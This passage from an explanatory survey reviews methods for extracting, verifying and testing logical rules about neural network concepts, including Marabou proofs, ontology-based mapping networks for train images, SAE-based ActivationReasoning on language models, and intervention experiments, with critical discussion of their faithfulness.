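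Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 in a small classifier of handwritten digits. On test images, the rule had a precision of 100% and a recall of 78%. However, it uses a layer of ten units that appears to be the output layer, with one score per digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and the scores for all other digits except 9 to be below 1,779. These thresholds already guarantee that 5 scores higher than those eight digits, so Marabou only had to prove that it also scores higher than 9. The rule therefore reveals little about how the network recognises a 5.

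A rule for the digit 2 is a better test because it uses a hidden layer of 32 units. The rule had 95% precision on test images and 18% recall. Marabou proved it against the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

Both proofs hold only while pixels and activations stay within the ranges found among the training images that fit the rule. If a proof fails over those ranges, the tool narrows them, eventually to a single image, for which the proof always succeeds. How much a "proved" rule guarantees therefore depends on how wide the final ranges were.

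Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP to find patterns that predict whether it will tell cars from trucks correctly. They had 263,168 activations per image and only 497 images. The rules were perfect on the training images, but with so many activations to choose from, some combination will separate a few hundred training images by chance. On the test images, the main rule for predicting correct answers had a precision of 67%. The reported percentages imply that CLIP was correct on 100 of the 149 test images, which is also 67%, so the rule did no better than picking images at random.

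### Justifying an answer from definitions

*Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) starts with an ontology, a set of definitions in description logic, instead of learning rules from activations. The images are simple drawings of trains, and each of three networks recognises one type of train with about 99% accuracy. The ontology defines a type B train as either a passenger train or a long freight train.

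For each concept in the ontology, they trained a small classifier, called a mapping network, to predict from the main network's activations whether the concept is present. They used 1,000 labelled images per concept, 200 of them to choose between versions of the classifier. Concepts relevant to the main network's task were usually the easiest to detect. None of the networks gave usable information about open-roofed wagons, which are irrelevant to all three types.

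The number of activations required varied widely. The researchers started with more than 10,000 and searched for a smaller set that worked as well. Two were enough to recognise an empty train and four to recognise a "war train", both with over 99% accuracy, but the search kept 2,374 for freight wagons in the type B network. Mapping networks can therefore supply statements about distributed concepts, which a label on a single unit cannot do.

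Suppose the network outputs "type B", and the mapping networks classify the train as long and freight but not passenger. By definition, a train that is long and freight is a long freight train, and every long freight train is type B. These two definitions and two observations justify the answer. A program finds every minimal set of definitions and observations from which the answer follows.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this on 1,000 images per network. Every justification the program found was correct for 85.5% of the type A images, 94.2% of type B and 90.6% of type C. A justification counted as correct if the mapping networks had identified its concepts correctly. The researchers describe the justifications as plausible accounts, which need not match how the network reached its output even when they are correct in this sense.

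### Reasoning with a language model's concepts

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, apply rules to language models while they run. They define a concept by three things:

- A name, such as "bridge".
- A representation, which calculates a score from SAE features. It can be a single feature, a weighted sum of several, or a small decision tree. A tree can express conditions such as "a slur, but not in an educational text".
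- A threshold, which they choose to give the highest average of the true-positive and true-negative rates on labelled words.

The system treats a concept as a true statement when its activation exceeds its threshold. It then applies user-supplied rules, adds the conclusions to the list of true statements, and repeats until nothing new follows. For example, it can infer "Golden Gate Bridge" from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", even if the SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

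The system can also steer the model towards a conclusion by changing the activations h:

h′ = h + α‖h‖d

Here d is the direction in which the concept's SAE features push the model's activations, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept.

Helff and colleagues tested the system on three sets of reasoning problems. PrOntoQA requires one or more steps of deduction. In Rail2Country, the colours of a train's cars have to be matched with a country's flag, and the harder version replaces "red" with phrases like "coloured like a tomato". ProverQA contains deductions in more varied language. The table gives the share of correct answers, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for comparison:

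| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | With rules | Gemma 2 9B | With rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0% | 95.0% | 48.5% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3% | 95.3% | 47.9% | 93.5% | 66.4% |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 93.7% | 82.7% |
| Rail2Country, colours described | 29.7% | 62.7% | 25.7% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8% | 70.8% | 25.8% | 69.6% | 46.4% |

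The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because the researchers put the rules from each problem directly into the reasoner, while GPT-4o had to find them in the text and apply them itself. This also explains why five steps were no harder than one. A logic program makes no mistakes in its deductions, so label errors add up only with the number of statements that come from activations. The results show that people can read concepts from activations accurately enough to reason with them, but not that Llama or Gemma reasons by such rules.

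A fourth test used BeaverTails, a collection of texts in 14 categories of unsafe content, with rules such as "if terrorism, then unsafe". Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, averaged 57.9% with the plain SAE features and 83.0% with decision trees. Even with trees, it was only 62.0% for misinformation. Helff and colleagues attribute such low scores to the SAE, which seems to have no suitable features for these categories.

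### Do the rules describe the network or replace it?

NeSyFOLD's rules produce the combined system's answers, so they explain those answers as far back as the filters, but the layers that compute the filters remain opaque. The rules describe the original network less faithfully, disagreeing with it on about one image in five even with Elite BackProp.

In one experiment, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues trained a network with their filter penalty alone, leaving out the usual classification loss. The network's average accuracy was 26%, no better than guessing, yet rules learned from its filters were 79% accurate. The rules agreed with the network 24% of the time. They would satisfy someone who needs a readable classifier, but would be useless for finding out why the network made a particular mistake.

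High agreement with a network's outputs doesn't show that a definition matches what the network computes either. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which a program learned definitions of the train types from the mapping networks' outputs. The learned definitions agreed with the three networks on 98.7% to 99.7% of images. For type B, the program found "a long freight train, or a passenger train that is not empty". The original definition lacks the condition "not empty", but passenger trains are never empty, so the two definitions always give the same result. Agreement therefore can't determine which of them is closer to what the network computes, if either is.

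Rules can rely on units that the network doesn't use. The idle copy of the wheel unit has no outgoing weights, but the rule "bus if the copy and the window unit are active" predicts the classifier's output perfectly.

Verification partly answers this objection. A proof covers every input in its region, including untested ones, so the match between pattern and answer can't be an accident of the test set. But the proof doesn't show that the pattern causes the answer. If activity in the wheel and window units guarantees the answer "bus", then activity in the idle copy of the wheel unit and the window unit guarantees it too, and a verifier could prove both rules.

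Interventions can distinguish the two. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite return to the network for type A trains. According to the ontology, a train with a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train, and every war train is type A. The researchers found 18 neurons whose activations clearly separate trains with a reinforced car from trains without one. They then set these neurons to their median values for trains with a reinforced car while the network processed other trains.

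If a train has a passenger car but no reinforced car, this change should usually turn the answer into "type A". Changing a copy of the concept that the network didn't use would not have this effect. When the ontology predicted a new answer, the network gave it 99.8% of the time. When the ontology predicted no change, the answer stayed the same 99.0% of the time. For passenger cars, the network gave the predicted new answer in 92.8% of cases when the researchers added the concept and 91.0% when they removed it.

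The researchers chose how many neurons to change by checking, on separate validation images, how often the answer changed as the ontology predicted. This favours groups of neurons that have the desired effect, but it can't easily explain such high rates on new images. A larger limitation is that the test measures only the final answer. The ontology derives "type A" from "war train", but the network may reach it another way. The researchers had also identified 11 neurons for "war train", so one could add a reinforced car in the same way and see whether those neurons respond, provided they come later in the network than the neurons being changed.
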